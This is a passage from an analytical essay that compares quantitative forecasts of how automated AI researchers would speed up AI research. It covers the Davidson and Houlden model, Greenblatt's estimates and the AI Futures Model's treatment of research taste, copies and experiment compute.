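The direct estimates are probably more reliable than the estimates from multiplying the separate gains. Those gains overlap, since an experiment without bugs is also a better-designed one, and most of the answers described only the experimental part of a project. Multiplying them also gives extreme results. The most optimistic researcher's four answers imply a speedup between 400x and 20,000x, while the fifth researcher's imply only about 1.5x, though that person directly estimated at least 3x.

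The scenario also gave the company free compute for its AI workers. If that compute came out of the experiment budget, the speedups would be smaller. Assuming the pace of research scales with the square root of experiment compute, giving the AI workers 15% of the research compute would cut the pace by about 8%, and giving them 38% would cut it by about 21%. Both reductions are small compared with the tenfold disagreement between the interviewees.

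### Should a company run any AI researchers at all?

Inference Magazine goes further and argues that, because experiments are scarce, a company should not run any copies of an AI researcher unless the copies have better ideas than its best human researchers.

The argument starts from a rough guess that AI companies use only about 10% of their compute for experiments, with most of the rest serving customers and training models. AI researchers would have to run on chips from that 10%. The company already has more ideas than it can test, because if its experiment chips stood idle, its chief scientist would quickly hire more people. An idea 90% as good as the best human's would therefore never be tested, and the chips used to generate it would be wasted. Once some of the AI's ideas are 105% as good as the best human's, the company should start using them.

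The best-split calculation, by contrast, implies that running no copies is right only if additional labour is almost useless, because the first copies add far more to research than the experiments they displace. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, moving 1% of the experiment chips to AI researchers would be enough to run about 7,000 copies. If the company has 4,000 human researchers and the copies are no better or faster than they are, Davidson and Houlden's exponents imply that the pace of research would rise by about 36%. It would rise by 14% even with α at 0.22, the value that makes Dean's own split the best one.

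Companies' spending on human researchers suggests that running automated ones is worth the compute it takes from experiments. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips costs about $1.6 billion a year, or $16,000 per chip, by Inference Magazine's figures. A company that pays a researcher $1 million a year could rent about 60 chips for the same money. An equally able copy that needs fewer chips than that costs less than the human, and Dean's copies each need the equivalent of little more than one H100.

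The claim about ideas that are 90% as good also treats every idea from one source as equally valuable. In practice, ideas vary in quality, and a company tests only the best. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and the average AI idea is half a standard deviation worse than the average human one. If the AI produces 100 times as many ideas, it produces about 24 that are good enough for the human top 1% for every one that humans produce.

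However, the company has to recognise those 24 before it tests them, or it will use up its experiments on the mediocre majority. Inference Magazine says judging whether a model's ideas are better than a researcher's is particularly difficult. Adding copies helps find ideas, but it helps much less with choosing between them if every copy has the same poor judgement.

AI researchers could also be useful without ideas of their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI systems as good as the best human coders would make research about five times faster, even if people still chose the experiments. These systems would catch bugs before a run starts, stop failed runs early, and write code quickly enough for a company to concentrate its compute on one urgent project at a time. Inference Magazine predicts much smaller gains, on the grounds that writing code is a small part of a researcher's job.

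Inference Magazine allows for two exceptions to its argument. If inference needed very little compute, running copies of AI researchers would take few chips away from experiments. And if AI researchers could predict experimental results much better than people, they could raise output without running more experiments.

### Why scarce experiments favour quality

The second exception matters most for the choice between a few strong copies and many weak ones. Better judgement about which experiments to run makes each experiment yield more, which has the same effect as adding experiment compute. When experiments are the scarce input, this is more valuable than the labour that extra copies add.

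The CES function shows how much more valuable a better model is than extra copies of the old one. Suppose a company starts with the ASARA workforce, and a better model doubles the useful results from each experiment and changes nothing else. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the company could get the same gain from 3.2 times as many copies of the old model. At a ρ of −0.1 it would need about 8 times as many, and at −0.2 about 57 times. At −0.4, no number would be enough, because the better model takes research past the old model's ceiling.

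Doubling the yield of experiments may be a modest improvement by human standards. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to choosing experiments better.

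Others doubt that judgement can improve much further. One researcher in the Forethought interviews said that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. According to Inference Magazine, the people who decide which ideas to try at the largest scale are probably already close to that limit. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible judgement would be at least 1,000 times as productive as that of top humans, but none of these views is based on a measurement.

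A company doesn't have to use the same model for every job, though. Copies of cheaper models can write much of the code and watch runs for errors. The best model is most worth paying for when a poor decision would waste a large experiment.

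## Converting quality into headcount: the Davidson and Houlden model

In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put quality and headcount on a single scale by measuring software in parallel copies. When new software makes each copy more capable or faster, they "translate such improvements to an equivalent increase in parallel copies".

In this unit, the exchange rate between two models is the ratio of their software levels. A quality gain that counts as three doublings of software has an exchange rate of 8.

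The unit makes the simulated workforce grow much faster than the real one. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every 8 or 9 months. They shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Then they halve it to 3 months, because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies. If a company with 1,000 copies put a year of this progress entirely into quality, it would still have 1,000 copies, but they would count as 16,000 in the model.

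Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, uses the same unit but says its meaning is less clear before AI can do all of the research. Until then, extra copies can't do the tasks that still need people, so it's unclear how many of them would match a better model. The three-month doubling time nevertheless describes those earlier years.

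### What a doubling of training efficiency is worth

Suppose new algorithms halve the compute a company needs to train a model of a given capability. Splitting its response into two steps makes it easiest to see what the company gains.

It first uses half the compute to train a model only as good as the old one. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, this model has about 29% fewer parameters, so the same chips can run 41% more copies of it, which is half a doubling on a log scale.

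The company then spends the compute it saved on a more capable model. Each copy does better research but costs more to run. Let $N$ be the number of times this step doubles research output per unit of inference compute, after allowing for the higher running cost. The whole gain is then

$$\text{doublings of software} = N + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The second step returns the model to its original size, so the company has as many copies as it had at the start, and all of the benefit is in quality. In comments addressed to Greenblatt, Davidson estimates that $N$ is between 1 and 2 and that the total is about 2. With a total of 2, the better model is equivalent to four times the headcount.

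Half a doubling is at the low end for the first step. An appendix to the Davidson and Houlden paper suggests that quadrupling training efficiency makes models two to four times cheaper to run, or half a doubling to a full doubling for each doubling of training efficiency. Eth and Davidson also cite OpenAI's measurements of image-recognition systems, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. If language models behaved the same way, the total would be about half a doubling higher.

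Davidson and Houlden estimate the total at about 1.7 doublings from toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They trust the experiments more and settle on 2. The table shows what each figure implies if a company uses the whole gain for quality. The last column raises the number of copies to the power of 0.3, the paper's median for $p$, the product of the labour share and the parallel penalty.

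| Evidence | Doublings of copies per doubling of training efficiency | Value of $N$ | Copies that match ten times the effective compute | Pace of research with ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy experiments | 1.7 | 1.2 | 50× | 3.2× |
| Value used in the model | 2 | 1.5 | 100× | 4.0× |
| Human productivity | 2.5 | 2.0 | 320× | 5.6× |

Because the estimates are exponents, seemingly small differences between them change the exchange rate a lot. For a model with ten times the effective compute, the exchange rate based on the human evidence is six times higher than the one based on the experiments.

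The paper's main text doesn't describe the experiments or the productivity studies. The estimates of $N$ come from *Part 3*, the additional appendices to Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds. Experiments can vary the training compute of a small model directly, but only on tasks that a small model can do. Productivity studies can cover real jobs, but because people have no training compute to vary, estimating $N$ from them requires a further assumption about how ability grows with scale.

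Brain size illustrates how such an assumption might work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson notes that a 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Doubling training compute makes a compute-optimal model 41% bigger. If model size were related to IQ as brain size is, that increase would be worth about 18 IQ points, or 1.2 standard deviations.

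Doubling effective compute would count as 1.9 doublings of copies if each standard deviation were worth three times as many researchers, and as 1.2 if it were worth twice as many. The 1.9 figure is close to Davidson and Houlden's, but only because of the value chosen for a standard deviation. The correlation may also be a poor guide to AI. Davidson points out that a bigger model is trained on more data, whereas a person with a bigger brain isn't, so models may gain more from scale.

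### Why Greenblatt's figure is about half as large

In an appendix to an online discussion of how far AI could advance without a large expansion of chip production, Greenblatt estimates the same relationship and gets an exponent of 1 to 1.1 instead of 2. Much of the difference comes from the unit. Greenblatt and Mallen, who started the discussion, measure labour in accelerated employees, so labour doubles when the company gains as much as it would if everyone worked twice as fast. They prefer this unit because companies really can make AI workers faster, and because faster workers are more useful than extra ones.

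With Greenblatt's parallel penalty of 0.7, doubling everyone's speed is equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many copies, or 1.4 doublings. Greenblatt's exponent is therefore 1.4 to 1.6 in Davidson and Houlden's unit, which is somewhat below the results of the toy experiments but much closer to 2 than it was before the conversion.

The two estimates also disagree about where the gain comes from. For a fixed inference budget, Greenblatt's formula is

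$$\text{labour} \propto c^{0.7}\,s^{0.3}\,q,$$

where $c$ is how many times cheaper each token becomes, $s$ is how many times faster each copy runs, and $q$ is how much more research a copy gets done per token. Greenblatt guesses that doubling algorithmic efficiency is about as hard as making a model of fixed capability 2.4 times cheaper to run. A smaller model is also faster, and Greenblatt takes the speed gain to be the cube root of the cost reduction, or about 1.3. With no change in $q$, labour then doubles exactly.

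Greenblatt thus gets an exponent of 1 from cheaper and faster copies alone, and adds at most 0.1 for higher productivity per token and work aimed specifically at speed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, cheaper running contributes only half a doubling, and capability contributes three times as much.

Greenblatt is unsure about the guess on cost and considers a wide range plausible. If reductions in running cost followed the scaling laws, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the same formula would give an exponent of only 0.4 without better quality. The company would then have more reason to invest in quality. Greenblatt's number is therefore weak evidence about how much quality is worth, even though it is fairly close to Davidson's.

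### Restating a genius as a crowd

A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper objected to restating capability as headcount at all. The commenter argued that a few months after full automation, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that no number of people could make in that time. Data on how AI progress responded to more human researchers would then be a poor guide to what such systems could do.

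Davidson agreed that better quality would probably drive most of the progress, but replied that the conversion only has to be right for small steps in quality. Perhaps no number of average researchers could replace a genius, but some number of them could probably match one researcher who is slightly above average. The model measures that small step and assumes that every further step of the same size helps just as much.

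In Davidson's illustration, making researchers one standard deviation more productive is worth tripling their number, and tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Repeating the step gives the following figures.

| Standard deviations above average | Counted as this many times the copies | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5× |
| 2 | 9 | 2.3× |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4× |
| 5.7 | 510 | 10× |
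| 10 | 59,000 | 58× |

A workforce of geniuses who make progress ten times as fast therefore counts as 510 times as many average researchers. In reality, even a million times as many average researchers might not match the geniuses. Davidson argues that this doesn't matter because a second unrealistic assumption offsets the first. The model assumes that tripling the number of copies always makes progress 1.5 times as fast, however many there already are. That would be absurd for literal copies, but here it represents the assumption that better quality keeps helping.

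The algebra supports this. Suppose each step in quality multiplies the pace by $m$. The model treats each step as equivalent to having $m^{1/p}$ times as many copies, so $k$ steps are equivalent to having $m^{k/p}$ times as many. The model then raises that number to the power $p$ to find the pace, which gives $m^k$. The copies cancel out, so the result depends only on the assumption that $m$ stays constant.

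This works only if $p$ is the same in both directions. The illustration implies a $p$ of 0.37, somewhat above the paper's median. If $p$ is 0.3, a step that makes progress 1.5 times as fast should count as 3.9 times the copies, not 3.

The simulations keep the conversion at two doublings while they vary $p$ from 0.15 to 0.6, so the two directions don't stay matched. Ten times the effective compute always counts as 100 times the copies, but it speeds up research 2-fold when $p$ is 0.15 and 16-fold when $p$ is 0.6. If the evidence showed a fourfold gain in pace, the conversion would have to rise to four doublings when $p$ is 0.15 and fall to one when $p$ is 0.6. Varying $p$ was meant to capture uncertainty about crowding, but it also changes how useful a smarter researcher is.

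### Where the two assumptions stop cancelling

The cancellation also fails if a company uses better software to run more copies. Suppose two companies each improve their software a thousandfold. One puts it all into quality, and the other runs a thousand times as many copies of its old model. The formula predicts that both will speed up about 8-fold. This could be right for the first company even if running huge numbers of copies is useless, because it doesn't do that. If the second can't usefully employ more than ten times its original headcount, its research becomes only twice as fast, and the formula overstates its speed by a factor of four.

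How much this matters depends on how companies use their gains. The Davidson and Houlden paper cites Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, which would think 4 times as fast and be much more capable. It puts the gain in capability at about three times the gap between a median expert and a top one.

In the model, a million times as much effective compute is equivalent to having a trillion times as many copies. The extra copies and extra speed account for only part of this, so quality makes up the rest in the table.

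| Part of the gain | Counted as this many times the copies | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many copies | 10³ | 8× |
| 4 times the speed | 10¹ | 2× |
| Better quality | 10⁸ | 250× |
| Total | 10¹² | 4,000× |

These figures leave out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so they aren't forecasts of the actual pace. But they show that literal copies account for only three of the twelve orders of magnitude. If copies stopped helping beyond ten times the original headcount, the total would fall from 4,000 to about 1,000. Ignoring such a limit would be a large error, but most of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, would remain.

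The assumption that quality keeps helping matters more. If each standard deviation added only half as much as the one before, in log terms, the second would raise the pace by 22% and the third by 11%. The combined gain in Davidson's illustration could never exceed 2.25-fold, but the model would keep multiplying by 1.5 for each standard deviation. A lower parallel penalty for literal copies wouldn't correct this overestimate, because crowding doesn't cause it.

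Returns to quality could also increase above the human range, in which case the model's estimates would be too conservative. The commenter argued that a system smarter than any earlier researcher may find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for them. A person who had read and understood the whole internet might have a similar advantage, because they would approach the field in a way no one had tried.

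Davidson found this plausible and suggested looking for the effect among the very best human researchers. If the effect is real, the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best should matter more than a comparison of the median with the best would suggest. No one has checked this, and even a clear result would cover only the top of the human range, and the model applies its constant rate far beyond that.

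### Checking the conversion against a survey

Davidson also compared the model's conversion with estimates from researchers at AI companies. The model's medians imply that ten times the effective compute makes research 4 times as fast, while the calculation based on the researchers' estimates gave only 2.2 times.

The Davidson and Houlden model combined Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey on how much faster progress would be with better researchers and Greenblatt's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to raise an AI from the level of a worse human expert to that of a better one. Spreading the speedup over that increase in compute gives the gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute.

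Davidson first used a survey answer of 2.5 times and got a gain of only 1.5 times for each factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that he had used the answer to the wrong survey question. The 2.5 is the gain from replacing a real company's staff with researchers who are all as good as its best, which is smaller because the company already has some of those people. The survey's figure of 6.25, for replacing a staff of median researchers with equally good copies of the best, suits an AI workforce better, because its copies all have the same ability and a better model improves every one of them at once.

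Davidson accepted the correction, which raised the result to 2.2. Under both results, going from the median to the best takes about 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, since 2.2^2.3 ≈ 6.25.

The remaining gap between 2.2 and 4 is large in headcount terms. With $p$ at 0.3, a 2.2-fold gain in pace is equivalent to 14 times as many copies, and a 4-fold gain to 100 times as many. The 14-fold increase corresponds to 1.1 doublings of copies per doubling of effective compute, well below even what the toy experiments found. Davidson took this as a sign that the model might give quality too much weight. The commenter who corrected the calculation thought that, with reasonable uncertainty about the inputs, 4 would still fall within a 90% interval.

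Part of the gap arises because the survey calculation leaves out the gains from running more copies and running them faster. Greenblatt assumed that a company would use some of its extra compute for both, as Davidson acknowledged. In Greenblatt's million-fold example, they multiply the pace by about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Including them raises the survey figure from 2.2 to about 3.5, close to the model's 4.

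The table of the million-fold gain leads to a similar conclusion. It leaves a factor of 250 for quality, spread over three gaps, each as large as the gap between a median expert and a top expert. Each gap would have to make research 6.3 times as fast, which is almost exactly the survey's 6.25. If a gap takes 2.3 orders of magnitude, as the survey calculation implies, a million-fold gain covers only 2.6 gaps, and each would have to make research about 8 times as fast.

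This makes the factor of 2 look more reasonable than the original comparison did, but the support for it is weak. The survey had eight respondents, Greenblatt's mix of copies, speed and quality is a guess, and both calculations assume that gains above the human range are as large as those within it.

### Would doubling the copies be better?

Davidson noticed that the survey-based result, combined with the model's other assumptions, seemed to imply that doubling effective training compute while keeping the number of copies fixed would help less than doubling the number of copies. Davidson thought this was probably wrong.

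At the paper's median values, the remark is true of the first result, 1.5, but not of the corrected one. If ten times the effective compute multiplies the pace by $m$, doubling effective compute multiplies the pace by $2^{\log_{10} m}$, while doubling the number of copies multiplies the pace by $2^p$. Doubling the copies increases the pace more only if $p$ is greater than $\log_{10} m$, which is the elasticity of the pace with respect to effective compute.

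| Gain from ten times the effective compute | Elasticity | Gain from doubling effective compute | Gain from doubling copies, $p$ = 0.3 | Copies are better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (uncorrected survey figure) | 0.18 | 13% | 23% | $p$ > 0.18 |
| 2.2× (corrected survey figure) | 0.34 | 27% | 23% | $p$ > 0.34 |
| 4× (model's medians) | 0.60 | 52% | 23% | $p$ > 0.60 |

With the corrected figure, better training is slightly better than extra copies at the median. Extra copies would be better across about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's distribution for $p$, and also with Greenblatt and Mallen's exponents, which give a $p$ of 0.42. In the comments to Greenblatt, however, Davidson preferred a stronger parallel penalty than the one in the paper. The stronger penalty lowers $p$ to 0.2 and makes extra copies less attractive.

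The comparison ignores what each option costs. If the company doubles its effective compute by using more chips for training, each copy of the compute-optimal model costs 41% more to run. If it uses better algorithms instead, the cost per copy need not rise. Doubling the number of copies always doubles the total cost of running them.

A company choosing between existing models has to compare the exchange rate with the difference in running costs. Based on benchmark prices, a model ten times cheaper is about 11 months behind the frontier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the frontier model has about 8 times as much effective compute as the cheaper one. Under Davidson and Houlden's conversion, each frontier copy is worth 68 cheaper copies but costs only as much as ten. Under the survey-based figure, it is worth only 11, so the two options are almost equally good.

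The true exchange rate is probably above 11. The survey calculation treats a compute increase as going entirely into quality, but Greenblatt expected it to go partly into copies and speed. The calculation therefore understates what the increase would achieve if all of it went into quality. The 11-month lag is also probably too short for open-ended research.

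## Keeping quality apart from headcount: Greenblatt and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden need an exchange rate between ability and copies because their model measures every improvement in copies. Two other forecasts measure ability on its own scale. One is Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, the source of Davidson and Houlden's million-fold example. The other is the AI Futures Model, whose creators at the AI Futures Project call parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality".

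### What each tenfold gain buys

Greenblatt's median guess is that a company going as fast as it can would gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI takes over its research. That is about five years of progress at the current rate. To picture the result, Greenblatt picks one mix of copies, speed and quality that seems achievable and applies it to every tenfold gain.

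Greenblatt defines quality gains in two ways. In the first, each tenfold gain improves the AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, such as from the 1,000th best engineer to the 50th. Once the AI ranks first, he compares it with the best person across several Earths. In the second, each tenfold gain adds 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within the profession.

| | At full automation | Gain per OOM | After six OOMs |
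|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3× | 20 million |
| Speed, relative to a human | 50× | 1.25× | 200× |
| Labour, in human equivalents | 1 million | 3.75× | 4 billion |
| Quality by rank in AI research | 10th best human | 20× | Best across 10 million Earths |
| Quality in SDs in AI research | 0.5 below the best human | 1.2 | 6.7 above the best human |

Greenblatt rounds up generously to reach a workforce of 4 billion human equivalents. Tripling the number of copies six times gives 15 million, each running at about 190 times human speed, so the workforce would amount to 2.8 billion human equivalents. The rank would be the best across 6.4 million Earths.

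Greenblatt gives several reasons why the company would add extra copies at all. Some tasks gain little from intelligence, and training runs need to be short. Greenblatt also expects the company to run many weaker models anyway, because they are cheap and fast, so a mix with many copies is more realistic. A company can also train several models and use a different mix for each job. The table shows one possible mix, which Greenblatt doesn't claim is the best.

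### Ranks and standard deviations

The two quality scales agree over most of the human range and then diverge. Greenblatt gives the example of a profession with 2 million members whose ability follows a bell curve. Someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone at 3 SDs 2,700th, and someone at 4 SDs 63rd. Someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best member. Each extra SD therefore improves a person's rank by a larger factor than the one before.

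On this curve, a gain of 1.2 SDs is worth a 20-fold better rank for someone around the 93rd percentile. For the tenth-best person in the profession, it is worth a factor of about 500. If $x$ is the gain in effective compute in OOMs and $a$ is a constant, the fraction of people who are still better than the AI is

$$10^{-ax}\ \text{(rank)} \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad 10^{-(ax)^2}\ \text{(standard deviations)}.$$

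The table starts both versions from the tenth-best person and shows how many Earths one would have to search to find a human as good as the AI.

| Gain in effective compute | Rank version | SD version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 Earths | 50 |
| 2 OOMs | 40 | 110,000 |
| 3 OOMs | 800 | 900 million |
| 6 OOMs | 6.4 million | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The Earths are only an aid to intuition. Greenblatt thinks that human ability probably reaches its limit between 7 and 9 SDs above the median, if only because of physical limits on the brain. An AI that gains 1.2 SDs per OOM would pass that limit after two to four OOMs. Beyond it, the scale extrapolates whatever makes some people better than others to levels no person could reach.

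Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, and the main argument for them comes from Go. The best Go program a company could now train with 10²⁵ operations might be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. Under the rank version, matching the best player from a billion Earths would take about 7 OOMs. Greenblatt thinks the program would beat that player easily, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a worthy opponent. However, Greenblatt expects ranks to be more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has historically crossed that range more slowly than the SD version predicts.

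The company gains much less quality under the rank version, where six OOMs convert to only about 3 SDs, compared with 7.2 under the other version.

### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's estimate rests mainly on tests that both people and older models had taken. GPT-4, from 2023, beat GPT-3.5, from 2022, by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP Calculus. These gaps average 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt puts GPT-4's advantage in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, so the average gap implies 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude (OOM).

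OpenAI's first reasoning models fit the same pattern. Scores on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on the AIME mathematics competition rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible for the earlier step. But this comparison concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, so the same increase in compute for general training might have helped less.

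Go suggests a much higher figure. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. It gained roughly 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt discounts this because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, the larger final version needed more compute to reach the same levels, and the original AlphaGo probably crossed the human range more slowly. Without search during play, the gain might be close to 1 SD per OOM. The relationship between brain size and IQ gives 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, depending on how one equates a bigger brain with more training, but Greenblatt gives this estimate little weight.

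None of these tests involves research. A model can gain a standard deviation on the LSAT without getting better at deciding which experiment to run. The exams are also too easy for current models, so the series can't be extended to them.

Greenblatt also tries a method that doesn't use tests. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. Five years of progress would then cover that gap 2.5 times. Greenblatt puts the gap at about 3 SDs of the wider profession, so the total is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the first method. The result depends on how much AI was already speeding up research while it crossed the gap. If AI crosses the gap in one year while research runs at three times its normal pace, the gap represents three years of normal progress. Five years would then cover the gap only 1.7 times, which is about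 5 SDs.

### How the AI Futures Model combines labour and taste

Greenblatt describes how able the researchers would be but doesn't calculate how much faster they would make progress. The AI Futures Model does. It treats research as a series of experiments. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. With labour and compute measured relative to their starting levels, the core equations are

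$$X = \left[w\,C^{\zeta\rho} + (1-w)\,L^{\lambda\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \frac{\dot S}{S} = T\,X\,S^{-\beta}.$$

$X$ is the rate at which the company completes experiments, $C$ is experiment compute, $L$ is coding labour, $w$ is the weight on compute and $T$ is research taste. As before, $S$ is software and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The median value of ρ is −0.155, so labour and compute are slight complements. The exponent ζ is 0.65, so extra compute has diminishing returns. The parallel penalty λ is about 0.5, so a hundred times as much coding labour is equivalent to ten times the speed.

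To calculate coding labour, the model adds human and AI labour on each type of coding task, then combines the tasks so that a shortage in one holds back the rest. AI labour is the compute running the AI coders multiplied by their efficiency at the task. Running more copies, making them faster and improving their coding all raise $L$, and the same penalty applies to all three.

Because ρ is negative, extra coders can raise $X$ only up to $w^{1/\rho}$ times its starting value if compute stays fixed. The AI Futures Project is very unsure how high this limit is. Its 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200.

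The table uses a ceiling of 20, the middle of that interval on a log scale. This is reasonable for an illustration because the formula then predicts that a company with a tenth of the compute would be 62% slower, close to the 60% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for frontier companies. One extra SD of taste makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and the last column shows how many times more coding labour the company would need to match that.

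| Coding labour, relative to start | Pace of research | Gain from doubling coding labour | Extra coding labour worth one SD of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 14% | 11× |
| 1,000 | 2.9× | 9% | 38× |
| 1 million | 6.1× | 6% | 440× |
| 1 billion | 9.7× | 4% | 120,000× |

Even a billion times as much labour gets research only halfway to the ceiling. Long before the company reaches it, the exchange rate is so high that adding coders is a poor way to speed up research. The rate also depends heavily on the ceiling. In the first row, one SD of taste would be worth 5 times the coding labour if the ceiling were 200, and 280,000 times if it were 2.

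Taste multiplies the whole expression, so doubling it doubles the pace however many coders the company has. Trammell likewise treats better taste as a way for AI to speed up research that is separate from adding researchers. Taste also takes little compute in this model. An AI that replaces all of the company's coders may use up to 5% of the company's compute. One that also matches the company's best researcher's taste gets another 1% for that, because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

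The model assumes there is a best possible way to choose experiments, so taste also has a limit. Returns to improving taste shrink as AI approaches that limit. The AI Futures Project says this usually doesn't affect the path to superintelligence much.

### What one standard deviation of taste is worth

The model gets the value of taste from differences among human researchers. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and, in the December 2025 version, gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. That percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, then for a researcher $z$ SDs above the median

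$$T = 3.7^{\,z/3.1} \approx 1.53^{\,z}.$$

The 3.7 is close to the factor of 3.25 that respondents in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey attributed to choosing experiments better.

A survey of 12 people supports using the same factor throughout the human range. The AI Futures Project used it to compare the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain per SD between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. This is a rough version of the check that Davidson suggested for increasing returns near the top, and it shows no sign of them. Lifland, one of the model's creators, advises taking it with "a huge grain of salt".

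AI researchers gain taste steadily with each doubling of effective compute. They replace every human whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average across the resulting staff of humans and AIs. An all-human staff averages about 1.09 times the median, since the best researchers pull the average up. An AI with median taste would raise this average by only 12%, because half of the staff are already better. At 1 SD above the median the gain is 46%, and an AI as good as the 99.9th percentile makes research 3.4 times as fast.

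The AI Futures Model's median values imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI taste by about 1.8, an improvement of 1.35 SDs. Greenblatt's figure is 1.2 SDs, so the two forecasts of how fast quality improves are close. Their units are also similar, because Greenblatt puts the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers at about 3 SDs.

Combining Greenblatt's six-OOM mix with the AI Futures Model therefore gives an estimate of the mix's effect on research. The table is for a company that starts with 1,000 times the coding labour of a human staff, as it would if Greenblatt's million human equivalents replaced 1,000 people. The figures again use a ceiling of 20 and leave out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

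| Part of the gain | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Model, quality in SDs | AI Futures Model, quality by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the copies at 4 times the speed | 16× | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| Better quality | 250× | 21× | 3.5× |
| Total | 4,000× | 48× | 8× |

The totals differ by a factor of 80 to 500. Extra copies bring a constant return under Davidson and Houlden's exponents, whereas in the AI Futures Model their return shrinks as experiments run short. The model's figures for quality are lower partly because taste covers only choosing and interpreting experiments. Greenblatt's smarter researchers would also write better code, but the model counts that as coding labour, which adds little at this stage.

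Both quality figures in the AI Futures columns also assume that an SD above the best human is worth as much as an SD below. Greenblatt finds it plausible that returns fall sharply just past the human range in some fields. He doesn't expect them to fall immediately in AI research, because the best people there achieve far more than the median with the same compute. But six SDs past the best human is a longer extrapolation than the distance from the median to the best, and human data can't show what happens that far out.

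### When taste alone would make progress accelerate

Since taste doesn't depend on headcount, the AI Futures Project asks whether it could drive accelerating progress by itself. It calls this a taste-only singularity. Suppose AI has taken over all research, and coding labour, experiment compute and training compute stay fixed. Effective compute then grows only through software. If each doubling of effective compute produces $m$ doublings of taste, $T$ is proportional to $S^m$, and the growth equation becomes

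$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}.$$

Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the pace of research takes

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project calculates its median result with the values 0.315 for β and 0.248 for $m$, which gives a $b$ of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer. Taste alone therefore isn't enough in the median case, but $b$ is below 1 in 38% of simulations. In 17%, it is below 0.7, at least as fast as in the model behind AI 2027.

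This condition is narrower than Davidson and Houlden's $r$ above 1 because it excludes extra copies. In the full model, coding automation and growing compute also speed up research, so AI can become superintelligent within a few years even when taste alone would not sustain acceleration.

The AI Futures Project raised its estimates for taste in a 2026 revision, after a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research convinced Eli Lifland that AI's taste was improving faster than expected. Lifland increased the model's taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the top researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7 to 4. Colleagues Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo use even steeper slopes.

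| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste, relative to the median | Implied length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.20 |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that nothing else in the model changed. Halstead's and Kokotajlo's median values would then produce a taste-only singularity, while Lifland's would still fall slightly short. So the forecasters disagree about whether progress would accelerate without extra workers, even though their estimates of taste differ by much less than a factor of two.

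The same revision makes very fast progress less likely in another way. The earlier version let AI benefit from better algorithms as soon as researchers found them. The new one also simulates the training run a company needs before its leading model improves. This delays gains in taste, which exist only in the new model's weights. The delay has less effect on discoveries that let the current model run on less compute, so a company between training runs may still have reason to add copies.

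### Objections to the taste model

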